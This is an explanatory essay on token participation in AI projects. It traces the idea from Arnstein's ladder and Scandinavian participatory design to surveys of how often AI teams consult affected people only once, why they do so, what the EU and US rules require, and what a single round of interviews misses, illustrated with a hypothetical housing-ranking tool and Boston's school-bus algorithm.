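# Token participation in AI projects: why consulting affected communities once falls short

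## What is token participation?

Token participation lets people give their views on a decision but gives them no means of changing it. The best-known version of the idea comes from American city planning in the 1960s. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence because many teams that build AI systems interview or survey the people those systems will affect, then call the work participatory. Critics mostly accept that the teams listen, but object that the people consulted have no power over what happens next.

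In a hypothetical case, a city has more applicants for public housing than apartments, so its housing department builds a tool to score and rank applications. Before launch, staff interview fifteen tenants for an hour each and write up the themes, and then the engineers finish the tool. The department's annual report states that the city "engaged the community", but none of the tenants hear from the department again.

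The affected community is everyone whose life an AI system changes, whether or not they use it or chose it. Here, that is far more than fifteen people. It includes everyone on the waiting list, their families, and people who will apply next year. It may not include most of the fifteen, because they already have apartments and the tool will never rank them unless they ask to move. The department ran a one-off consultation, meaning a single round of interviews, surveys or workshops after which participants have no further role. The consultation was also token, because nothing obliged the department to act on what it heard.

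The sentence in the annual report is a separate problem called participation-washing, which means presenting a project as participatory to gain legitimacy without sharing any decision. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) use the word more loosely in *Power to the People?*, to cover weak execution as well. The narrower sense is more useful here, because token participation can be honest. If the report had said "we interviewed fifteen tenants and then decided for ourselves", the interviews would still have been token, but the city would not have been participation-washing.

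### Arnstein's ladder

The standard way of grading participation dates from 1969, when Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranked eight kinds by how much power citizens had over the final plan. Arnstein took her examples from urban renewal, anti-poverty programs and Model Cities, a federal program for rebuilding poor neighborhoods. She had been the program's chief adviser on citizen participation. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, so she did not count a process as participation if it left power where it was.

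She called the two lowest rungs nonparticipation. In *manipulation*, officials seat residents on an advisory committee to win them over or to display their support. On the urban renewal committees she described, officials advised the citizens rather than taking advice from them. In *therapy*, organizers treat the participants themselves as the problem. For example, a father in Pennsylvania complained to his local anti-poverty agency after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died. The agency's board invited him to child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

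*Informing* is a one-way flow of information from officials to residents. At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. The neighborhood was half black and half white, and the city wanted four of the six in the white half. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most of the residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the city could afford a fairer split.

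*Consultation* asks people for their views through attitude surveys, neighborhood meetings and public hearings, but doesn't assure them that anyone will take their answers into account. Arnstein also distrusted the answers. Repeated surveys had found that poor housewives wanted playgrounds most, but most of the women had replied without knowing their options, and had asked for something small in the hope of getting it. She suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility.

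*Placation* gives residents some seats on a board, but too few to win a vote, or lets them advise indefinitely while officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is feasible. Arnstein grouped informing, consultation and placation together as tokenism because in all three the same people keep the power to decide.

Consultation can still change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents pointed out that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare checks, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of holding classes. But this happened only because the planners were willing to change their minds, and the residents would have had no recourse if the planners had refused.

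At *partnership*, residents and officials negotiate how they will share decisions, and afterwards neither side can change those rules alone. Philadelphia was Arnstein's main example. Residents there made the city replace the participation section of its Model Cities application with one they had written. Their federation of neighborhood groups got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month to run its organization and pay its own staff. The city agency could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled its differences with the federation. This veto and the independent funding put Philadelphia above placation, even though residents held a minority of the seats. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents forced them to.

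The levels above partnership are *delegated power*, where residents have the dominant say in a program, and *citizen control*, where they govern it. In New Haven, a neighborhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and a majority of the board seats. No Model City reached citizen control, because federal law left final approval with city councils.

The fifteen housing interviews belong on the consultation rung. A leaflet about the tool would have counted as informing, and putting two tenants on a twelve-person advisory board would have counted as placation. To reach partnership, the department would need to give a tenants' association something like the Philadelphia veto, so that the scoring rules could not take effect while a dispute over them was unresolved.

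The ladder is crude, as Arnstein acknowledged. She wrote that real programs might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to moving up it, which include racism and paternalism among officials and, among residents, the difficulty of organizing a representative and accountable group. That last obstacle is serious in the housing case because applicants are scattered across a city and have little in common except a waiting list, whereas tenants in one building can form an association fairly easily.

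### How the idea reached AI

A separate line of thought, about technology rather than town planning, began in Norwegian industry. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace it to the early 1970s, when computer professionals began working with the Iron and Metalworkers Union. One of them was Kristen Nygaard, who had co-developed the programming language Simula. Pelle Ehn, a researcher in the same movement, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the union's project began as conventional research. Researchers would study computer-based planning systems, and local unions would serve as reference groups. When the union found that it could not apply the results, local unions took over choosing the problems, groups of workers met at least twice a week to study them, and the researchers assisted.

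The best-known product was a set of "data agreements". The national agreement, signed in April 1975, required employers to tell shop stewards about new computer systems before carrying out decisions, and to give them access to the documentation. A right to hear and comment still falls short of partnership on Arnstein's ladder. A 1977 Swedish law went further by requiring employers to negotiate before major changes, though they could decide alone if the talks failed. Unlike the fifteen tenants, the metalworkers had an organization that could bargain.

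Large American companies also adopted participatory design in these decades, but according to Birhane and colleagues, they involved end users to make better office products faster and more cheaply, without concern for whether those users gained any power.

The harshest warning comes from international development. Participation entered that field as a radical objection to projects planned by foreign experts, and it soon became routine. In *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001), social scientists and development specialists argued that it could serve an unjust exercise of power. *Tyranny/Transformation* (Christens and Speer, 2006) sets out the criticisms that agencies and funders keep control of decisions behind participatory language, that public meetings reproduce local hierarchies because people with little standing speak up at their own risk, and that enthusiasm for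 participation crowds out any discussion of other methods. Christens and Speer write that local involvement often just lends credibility to decisions outsiders have already made. In a second collection, edited by Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan in 2004, contributors argued, without trying to refute these criticisms, that participation can shift power under particular conditions, including a state that responds to its citizens.

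Machine learning came to the argument late. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned the field against "participation-washing" and separated three things that go by the name of participation:

- *Participation as work* is the labor that AI systems run on, such as labeling images or solving the puzzles by which websites tell people from bots. Much of it goes unpaid, and people often do it without knowing.
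- *Participation as consultation* is a short, episodic project in which designers gather views and then design "for" a group.
- *Participation as justice* is a long-term relationship in which designers work "with" a group, in frequent contact. A later version by Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) adds that such partnerships aim at the structural causes of harm, for example by creating ways to seek recourse.

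Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can achieve participation as justice. They don't condemn consultation outright, and ask only that designers fit it to its context.

Their first category, hidden labor, is contentious. They count it as participation to show what developers owe the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are participating, and that participation should not be conflated with labor. This stricter definition is safer for judging whether participation is token. Sharvari Bondre, in an essay on participation in AI, notes that data labeling is already repackaged as community engagement, and a company that can count its labelers as participants can call almost any product participatory.

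Researchers have since applied Arnstein's ladder to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025), drawing on work by Sieber and colleagues, places users of AI systems on the informing or consultation rung at best. Mushkani's doctoral thesis on AI in public space, *The urban right to AI* (2026), includes a right "to participate as power" in the minimum a city owes its residents.

### Four modes and four questions

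Arnstein's eight-rung ladder of citizen participation was built for city programs and fits software projects awkwardly. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to deliberative democracy, and reduced the scale to four modes.

| Mode | What people do | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Tenants tell an interviewer what should count toward priority |
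| Include | Deliberate about options that others have set | Tenants debate three scoring formulas that the engineers wrote |
| Collaborate | Help create the candidate designs | Tenants and engineers draft formulas together, and the department picks one |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | A tenants' body runs the process and decides which tool, if any, the city uses |

The important step is from "include" to "collaborate", because people who help draw up the options have some influence over the result even if somebody else makes the final choice. Those who only pick from or comment on a finished list lack that influence, and Delgado and colleagues report that critics call this "pseudo-participation". The researchers intend the modes as descriptions and say that ownership is not the right goal for every project, though most of the AI projects they reviewed only consulted people.

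A mode is a summary, and it can hide a good deal. So the framework also puts four questions to any project.

Participation may be needed for an instrumental reason, because it will produce a better outcome, or for a normative one, because people ought to have a say in what affects them. "Better" is ambiguous, since it can mean a fairer waiting list or fewer complaints about the department.

*What is on the table?* The tenants could comment on what should count toward priority, but they had no say in whether software should rank families at all.

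*Who is involved?* Projects may seek out the people a decision will affect, draw a random sample, or take whoever is easy to reach. The department recruited fifteen current tenants but no applicants.

Participation can take different forms. A poll records the opinions people already hold, deliberation gives them evidence and time to revise those opinions, and a design workshop lets them make something.

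A project can do well on one question and badly on another. A random sample of two hundred applicants would do far better than the fifteen tenants on the question of who is involved, but the exercise would still be token if the city asked them only about the color of the application form.

### Too brief, or without power

People who object to the fifteen interviews usually have two complaints. One is that the consultation was too brief, because each tenant was interviewed for an hour before launch and nobody came back once the tool was in use. The other is that the tenants had no power, which would have been just as true after a hundred hours of interviews. These complaints are easy to confuse in Sloane and colleagues' scheme, which treats consultation as short-term and justice as long-term. Arnstein's ladder measures power but not time. Birhane and colleagues list duration and empowerment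 as separate attributes of any participatory exercise, and the historical cases suggest they are right to.

Ehn describes the clearest case of long participation without power, at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden. In 1974 the state railway announced a computer-based planning system that would break repair work into tiny timed steps, down to removing a single washer. Management set up project groups and gave the union at least one seat on each. Two years later the union, dissatisfied with its lack of influence, turned to outside researchers and started its own investigation with fourteen members. It became obvious, Ehn writes, that the union's chance of shaping the system through management's groups had been "more or less illusory". The groups discussed technical details, but how the shop would plan its work in future was never on the agenda. The union then demanded a halt until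 the two sides had agreed on the system's design and use. Management officially accepted that position, a concession the union had not won in two years of meetings.

The Model Cities program had the same problem. A federal staff study that Arnstein cites found residents who attended as many as three to five meetings a week but still did not know their minimum rights under the program. For instance, they did not know they could refuse technical help from city staff they distrusted.

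Participation can also be brief and carry weight. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance requiring a majority of the neighborhood's residents to approve every Model Cities plan in a referendum. Voting takes a few minutes. Federal law still gave the city council the final decision, but a plan that lost the vote failed a legal requirement. Objections raised in interviews could not have had that effect, however many residents made them.

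Citizens with power also need enough time to use it. Consultants who reviewed Model Cities in the northeastern states found that some citizens had direct responsibility for writing the plans, but so little time and independent technical help that they could produce only very traditional ones. A longer schedule and a few hired experts would have helped those citizens, whereas the repair workers in Örebro had already had two years and needed the right to stop the system.

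## How often do AI projects consult people only once, and why?

Most AI projects that call themselves participatory seem to consult people only once. The most detailed count comes from Delgado and colleagues, who also devised the four modes of participation. They published it in 2023, so it mostly describes work from before chatbots were widely used.

The researchers searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences for papers in which a team had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80 papers, covering systems for education, healthcare, public services, content moderation and other fields. They also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 accepted.

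Of the 80 projects, 68 asked people about their preferences or values, using methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play. Of those 68, 57 (84 percent) engaged people only once. Across all 80 projects, 18 papers described meeting the same participants more than once, and 62 (78 percent) did not.

| What the researchers looked for | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants had input into the user interface | 80 |
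| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants had input into the model | 8 |
| The team involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Relationships with a community helped decide who took part | 6 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

Every team let participants influence the interface, for example how the system explains its outputs. Only eight teams let them comment on the model, for example on which facts about a person it uses or what score triggers a decision. In the hypothetical housing department, a team that consulted tenants only on the interface would ask them how the priority score should look on screen, while the engineers decided how to calculate it.

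The zero in the last row is partly a result of the search method, because a team that participants had talked out of using AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. Still, the interviewees described the same limit from their own experience. They could often discuss with participants how an organization would deploy its AI, but not whether it should.

Project leads usually picked the participants themselves, and in 47 projects they based their choices on assumptions about a person's or group's background. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". None of the 80 teams brought participants in early to discuss what role those participants should have in the project.

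The search behind these figures missed journals, policy reports and community projects that never led to a conference paper, and some of the missed projects may have involved people more deeply. But the search also covered only teams that claimed to use participatory methods, so AI development as a whole very likely involves affected people less than these teams did.

### Why a newer collection looks more hopeful

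*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, gives a very different impression. It was built from an earlier collection of 95 by Magaña and Shilton and from further searches. Community-led projects are the largest group, with 39. Another 26 are co-design projects, 22 are forms of participatory governance, and only 6 are public consultations.

The two collections don't conflict, because they have different entry rules. The atlas only includes projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about the system. User testing without that influence doesn't count. The fifteen housing interviews would not qualify, but a conference paper about them could easily have been among the 80. Because the atlas's rule excludes most token consultations, the small number of consultations in it is weak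 evidence of how common they are overall.

Mushkani states that the atlas is not a census. It depends on what organizations put on the web, and the searches were mainly in English and German. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. The published counts don't show how many times people met, so some of the co-design projects may have been short.

The atlas does show where in a project people take part. A project can count under several stages:

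| Stage | Projects out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Nearly two thirds of the atlas projects involved people in formulating the problem, whereas only a tenth of the conference projects involved them to shape the system's purpose. The entry rule probably explains much of that gap. But both collections show very little participation in building the model, and I'd treat that as one of the firmer findings here because the researchers selected their projects in very different ways.

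The governance figures are less certain. Mushkani marked 24 of the 131 records as candidates for further review, and 9 of those covered participatory governance or public consultation. In such cases it is often hard to tell whether people are shaping an AI system or taking part in a wider policy debate.

### What happens inside companies

Neither collection provides much information about ordinary commercial development. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied it directly by comparing official guidance with what practitioners do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including government bodies, United Nations agencies and human rights groups, but left out guidance written by companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed 10 of them.

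Guidance and practice differ on the purpose of involving people. Most of the organizations (26 of 29) recommended it as a way to rebalance power over decisions. Only 11 percent of the practitioners said they had involved people to give agency to those the system affected. The most common reasons were to understand people's needs (58 percent) or concerns (52 percent) and to make the product more usable (48 percent).

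They also part over whom to involve. While 58 percent of practitioners had involved typical end users, the figures for everyone else were much lower:

- 32 percent said their system affected people who did not use it, but 11 percent had involved such people.
- 28 percent said their system affected the general public, but 4 percent had involved the public.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public. The result for the public is weak evidence, because 4 percent of 130 is about five people. A test on so few could easily miss a real difference, so the gap between 28 and 4 percent is more persuasive.

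Outsiders mostly came in late. The main methods were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent), which both need something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened in the later stages. None had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said managers or a client organization set the objective, and three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

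The sample probably makes the industry look better at involving stakeholders than it is. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who already cared about it. The participants were also mostly men based in the United Kingdom, and 99 of the 130 came from a platform that pays people to answer surveys.

There are signs that companies have involved users more since the early 2020s. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. They found little evidence from before 2022 that companies involved users when checking AI systems for problems such as unfairness. From 2023 on, more studies describe users testing and auditing products, or "red-teaming" them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. But companies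 usually contact users through their user researchers, and tend to do so after the team has settled the core features.

The outsiders who appear most often in these studies are end users, experts in fields such as medicine, and the hired workers who label data. People who are affected by a system but don't use it are not among these most common groups. This matters a great deal for public services. The users of a housing tool are the department's staff, so a company could consult them thoroughly without ever speaking to a family on the waiting list.

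### Deadlines and targets

Companies work to launch dates, and participation takes time. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three experts on public participation. Consultation came up more often than any other method, usually as a quick request for feedback on something that already existed. One practitioner said the goal of a product team "is to ship product", so anyone who proposes more participation is working against the team's incentives.

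Performance targets also discourage consultation. One person Delgado and colleagues interviewed said these targets "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down". If talking to affected people doesn't help a team meet them, employees have to argue for it separately. The interviewee wanted to "fight more with management" on behalf of those people. Another interviewee admitted that "participatory" work often meant two hours of participation.

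Deadlines help explain why the single round of consultation so often comes late. A team under pressure wants reactions to something concrete, and an interviewee in the survey by Kallina and colleagues said outsiders came in once there was something "we can give away or show". By then, changing the project's purpose would mean throwing work away, and a second round would come even later, when less could change.

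### Budgets

Participation also costs money. Projects have to find participants, pay them and run the sessions, then do much of this again for a second round. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In two of the studies, internal teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model but had too little money to recruit them and could not match their schedules. Participation is even harder for startups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have staff for this work.

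Companies can also easily cut the staff who might run participation, and losing them makes it hard to maintain an ongoing relationship with a community. Groves notes that Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022 and that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

Small budgets affect whom AI projects consult as well as how often. A researcher who built a system for allocating resources told Delgado and colleagues that the team "just decided to start with the people we could easily contact". This left out the people the team most wanted to benefit. Another interviewee had to include the project's sponsors.

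But budgets can't be the whole explanation, because companies find money to study their customers, as the 58 percent figure for end users suggests. They lack a business reason to spend it on people who will never buy or use the product.

### Unwelcome answers

Some managers would rather not know what affected people think. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said the results of consulting people could conflict with their organization's commercial interests. Seven said the results could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed about the product. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the danger of bad press.

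Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this is. In the larger survey, 23 percent of practitioners named their company's attitude as a barrier to involving people, which suggests that it isn't rare but that most did not see it as a barrier. I think it matters more than its frequency would suggest, because a longer schedule or a larger budget would not fix it. An interviewee in the study by Delgado and colleagues wanted participants to have the "actual ability to choose a product direction", but had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever allow it.

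### Trade secrecy

Secrecy limits what companies can show outsiders. A practitioner at a large technology company told Groves that outside experts usually come in under nondisclosure agreements, and that whatever they work on becomes the company's intellectual property. Those terms may suit a paid consultant, but they would be a serious problem for someone speaking for a community, who could not ask neighbors what they thought of the plan.

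Deng and colleagues found related obstacles. Company leaders are often reluctant to show users internal or experimental features without clear rules for managing the risk. In healthcare, privacy rules made it difficult for developers to share internal data even with the clinicians advising them. Those rules protect patients, so developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold information.

Companies are also secretive about participation itself. Several practitioners in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study would not give details of particular projects. One said that people who try this work may be "raked over the coals" in public, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. As a result, labs can't learn from each other's attempts, and outsiders can't count them. Groves accepts that labs may do more than the interviews revealed, but thinks it more likely that they rarely use these methods. The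 interviews were in 2022, before most of the public-input exercises that large AI companies have announced.

The evidence that secrecy causes one-off consultation is weaker than the evidence for deadlines and budgets. It comes from a few interviews, and nobody seems to have compared secretive companies with open ones. Secrecy is still a plausible cause, because each extra round of consultation means telling more people about an unreleased product.

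### Academic funding cycles

University researchers face time pressure even without a product to ship. They need to publish quickly, fund their students and, if they are junior, win tenure. Building trust with a community takes years and may yield few papers. One academic interviewed by Delgado and colleagues pointed out that many projects also have to fit into a semester.

Another researcher had set up a project lasting several years "in the hope that I would get external funding down the line". If the money never arrives, the researcher has to leave, and the community loses a partner it has spent time on. When funding is this uncertain, offering a short study can be more honest than offering a long project.

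The count of 57 projects out of 68 comes from research papers, and some of the systems in them may never have gone into use. A team that built a prototype, published and moved on had no live system to consult anyone about. The count is therefore good evidence about research practice, but weaker evidence about city departments and companies whose systems stay in use for years. I have seen no comparable count for those.

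### Products meant to scale

When a system has a great many users, it is hard to discuss it with any of them. Delgado and colleagues interviewed someone who was designing a matching system for an online platform with hundreds of thousands of members. Only a few hundred were available for matching at any time, and the best way to match them changed as people came and went. The team ended up simulating the members' choices.

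General-purpose models also make consultation harder because nobody knows in advance what people will do with them. A practitioner told Groves that a medical device has a "very specific intended use", which gives participants something definite to discuss. A model that can draft a legal letter or tutor a child affects so many groups that it's unclear whom to invite.

It's also unclear who should invite affected people to participate. One company may build a general model, another may turn it into a product, and a city may buy that product. According to Deng and colleagues, the model's developer may have no access to data about real users, while the product's developer may know little about how the model was designed. If tenants complained about a housing office's chatbot, the city might be the only party to hear the complaints and the least able to change the model.

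Still, scale is a better reason for consulting only some people than for consulting them only once, because a sample of two hundred can meet again however many users the product has. One interviewee argued that full participation would mean people "literally coming to the office with me and making every decision". Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, and they seem right.

### The turn to proxies

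Teams that can't or won't keep going back to affected people often use a proxy, meaning a person, model or simulated respondent that stands in for them. Delgado and colleagues found three kinds of proxy.

*Stand-ins* speak for a group they know or resemble. In one education project, teachers played the part of children. Another team relied on policymakers to summarize affected users' views. A third project, a health counseling bot, used actors trained to play patients. Technology companies sometimes ask employees who share a background with the group to speak for it.

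*Go-betweens*, usually user research specialists, talk to participants and report the results to the engineers. This can help both sides understand each other, but it also keeps them apart. One interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

*Algorithmic proxies* are models that learn a person's preferences and vote in that person's place. Participants typically compare pairs of options, and the team trains a model on their choices. The researcher with the resource-allocation system used proxies because volunteers were waiting, so each decision had to be made in about a minute and a half, and nobody could vote a hundred times a day.

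Teams use proxies partly because of the other pressures, since proxies save time and money. But proxies also make one-off consultation more likely, because a team that has a stand-in no longer needs to go back to the people it represents. The clearest example is a trained model, which can keep voting for years after a single session, even though people's priorities may change. In the resource-allocation project, they had already changed by the end of training. Some researchers now use language models to generate answers to user research questions, which removes the need for even the first session.

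### What the law requires

Law could counter this, because companies take legal risk seriously. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 28 percent of practitioners said they involved people to meet legal requirements, and those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. But they often turned to lawyers and other experts. One interviewee wanted specialists to give "their professional OK". Legal pressure seems to lead companies to consult whoever can keep them out of trouble, so it matters a good deal whom the law requires them to consult.

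Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a duty to consult. It requires certain organizations to assess, before they first use a high-risk AI system, how it will affect fundamental rights. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, and what they will do if those risks materialize, including how people can complain. A European city with a tool for ranking housing applicants would probably have to do all this.

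As adopted, though, Article 27 did not require the city to speak to any applicants. The idea appears only in recital 96, in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which organizations "could" involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties. The Act also mentions the "promotion of stakeholders' participation" in design, but in a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct. None of these provisions requires an organization to respond to the people it consults.

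The EU has also delayed the duty to assess. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on the grounds that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It moved the start of obligations for high-risk uses, such as public benefits, from August 2026 to December 2027. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "greater allowances" for fundamental rights assessments among the changes. An amendment that loosens requirements is unlikely to have added a duty to consult.

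The United States went further for a short time, though only for federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10, which set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Where rights were at stake, agencies had to consult affected communities and use the feedback to inform their decisions. These were the right people to consult, but an agency could consider their feedback, reject all of it and still comply, and it did not have to explain its decision to them.

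A new memorandum, M-25-21, replaced it in April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much survived, including testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention. The new memorandum also keeps consultation, but refers to "end users and the public" instead of affected communities. This change could matter because end users are the easiest group to reach and the one that companies already consult most, and for many government systems they are the agency's own employees.

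The law can also keep people from participating. A researcher working on social welfare told Delgado and colleagues that children had a stake in the system but no say in it, because "by law they're not capable of making decisions".

Stronger duties might not improve consultation. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organization sets up the procedures a law requires and carries on as before. Their example is American employers, who responded to antidiscrimination law by building up human resources departments, sometimes without changing how they treated workers. An organization could easily satisfy a bare duty to consult in the same way, by holding one round of interviews and filing a report. Courts in some countries hold public bodies to stricter standards of fair consultation, but those standards come from general public law. The AI rules still require less than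 Sweden's 1977 law on workplace negotiations.

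## What does a single round of interviews miss?

Even if a law required the housing department to interview fifteen tenants, and the department did so honestly, the interviews would miss a good deal. Holding more of them at the same stage would only partly help. For example, in 2017 Boston's school district used an optimization algorithm to redraw bus routes and change school start times. The district held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses, but it dropped the plan a few weeks after releasing the new schedule.

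### The purpose is already fixed

A team has usually decided what the system is for before it interviews anyone, and it bases its questions on that decision. People can then comment on the system in detail without addressing its purpose, the decision that affects them most.

Boston wanted high schools to start later so that students would get more sleep. According to GBH (2017), a Boston public broadcaster, officials said they had to start elementary schools earlier to limit transportation costs. Parents of younger children protested that earlier dismissal would make them pay for more after-school care. Asking parents which start time they prefer cannot settle such a dispute, because the real choice was between spending more on buses and shifting the cost to families.

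In *Which Humans?*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) advise teams to begin with the problem and not with "AI as the assumed solution". One of their examples is child welfare, where agencies use algorithms to help place children and identify risks. Foster families and caseworkers could improve such a tool if a team interviewed them about it. But if the team asked them about the problem, they might say that the agency needs more caseworkers.

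### People cannot judge a system they have not lived with

People interviewed before launch have to imagine both the system and its effect on their own lives. Many will support the aim and later dislike the result. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), Boston's consultations did not effectively describe how the new school start times would change students' schedules, and families had no chance to try out the model. The backlash began when families saw how the changes would affect them.

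Those families could judge the schedule from a concrete result, even though they had not lived with it either. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes how researchers in San Francisco applied this by giving parents, principals and transportation coordinators interactive tools for exploring the trade-offs between possible schedules. The group converged on one schedule.

Better materials can therefore fix part of the problem before launch. They work well for start times because a parent who knows school will start at 7:30 can work out most of the consequences. A housing score is harder to judge in advance. An applicant who sees a sample score of 61 can't tell whether the real tool will make mistakes about people like them, or how much weight staff will give its scores.

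People also answer questions they have no way to answer. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) showed 30 residents of Los Angeles County mock-ups of a phone app that would rate a home's wildfire risk. The app had never rated a home, but 76.7 percent of them rated it as somewhat or very fair across neighborhoods. The researchers present this as a first reaction to a concept, but a less careful team could have reported that three quarters of residents found its tool fair.

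### Designers decide what the interviews meant

After a single round of interviews, someone has to turn hours of talk into a list of requirements without the participants present. Even a clear preference can be overridden at this stage. WBUR (2017), a local radio station, pointed out that respondents to Boston's survey overwhelmingly preferred a school start between 8:00 and 8:30. The district nevertheless cited the survey as evidence of its outreach while defending a plan that moved some schools much earlier. It had reasons for overriding the preference, but the families had no part in weighing them.

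Open-ended comments leave more room for interpretation. One Los Angeles resident worried about the wildfire app "selling my info to insurance companies". The researchers responded by requiring the app to explain how it uses data and to share nothing without explicit consent. That is a sensible reading, but the comment could also support a stricter rule, such as deleting every photograph once the app has produced a score. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not ask the resident which rule would be enough.

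*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) cites a review by Corbett and colleagues, which found that teams in many participatory projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

Researchers have also begun using language models to sort interview passages into themes. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a test by Ashwin and colleagues in which the models' errors varied systematically with the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education. These errors distort what particular groups seem to have said, whereas random errors would make the findings vaguer. A city consulting people about public services has reason to worry about those groups.

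An easy partial remedy is *member checking*, in which researchers take their interpretation back to the participants. Ajmani and colleagues did this during their interviews by repeating what they had understood and asking whether it was fair. Even a one-off consultation can include member checking, but this won't cover choices the team makes weeks later, such as which of two conflicting requests to drop.

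### A small sample misses rare harms

Suppose the housing tool harms 5 percent of the people it ranks, perhaps because it misreads the income of people who work irregular shifts. The department chooses fifteen interviewees by independent random draws from everyone the tool will rank. Each interview then has a 95 percent chance of missing the harmed group. The chance that all fifteen miss it is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent, which leaves about a 54 percent chance of interviewing at least one harmed person.

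Even if the department interviews such a person, it may not hear about the harm. If only a third of those affected would foresee the harm before launch, the share of people who could report it falls from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent, and the chance of hearing about it in fifteen interviews falls to 22 percent. The department would do much better with sixty interviews spread over the first year of use, when those harmed can recognize what has happened.

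| Interviews | Share of people who could report the harm | Chance of hearing about it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before launch | 1.7% | 22% |
| 60 before launch | 1.7% | 64% |
| 15 during use | 5% | 54% |
| 60 during use | 5% | 95% |

More interviews and later interviews both help, and the department needs both to reach 95 percent. Reaching 95 percent before launch would take about 180 interviews.

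It is optimistic to assume that interviewees are a random sample of the people affected. The department's fifteen interviewees already had apartments, so if the harm falls only on new applicants, interviewing more tenants will hardly ever reveal it. Interviews with fifteen neighbors from one building would also be less independent, because neighbors have similar lives, and so would provide less information than interviews with fifteen people from across the city.

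The 95 percent figure also assumes that the harm happened before the interview and that the person knows about it. If the harm builds up evenly over the year, some people interviewed early will not have experienced it yet, and the figure drops to about 78 percent. Others may never find out about it. Amsterdam piloted a program called Smart Check to select welfare applications for fraud investigation, and it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), applicants often got no clear reason. Applicants like these may not realize they have anything to report.

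A team may dismiss a single complaint as bad luck. Fifteen interviews include two or more people from the harmed group only 17 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for sixty interviews.

In the wildfire study, only one of the 30 respondents did not own a smartphone, which the proposed app would require. If the researchers had surveyed a random half of the respondents, they would have had an even chance of missing this problem.

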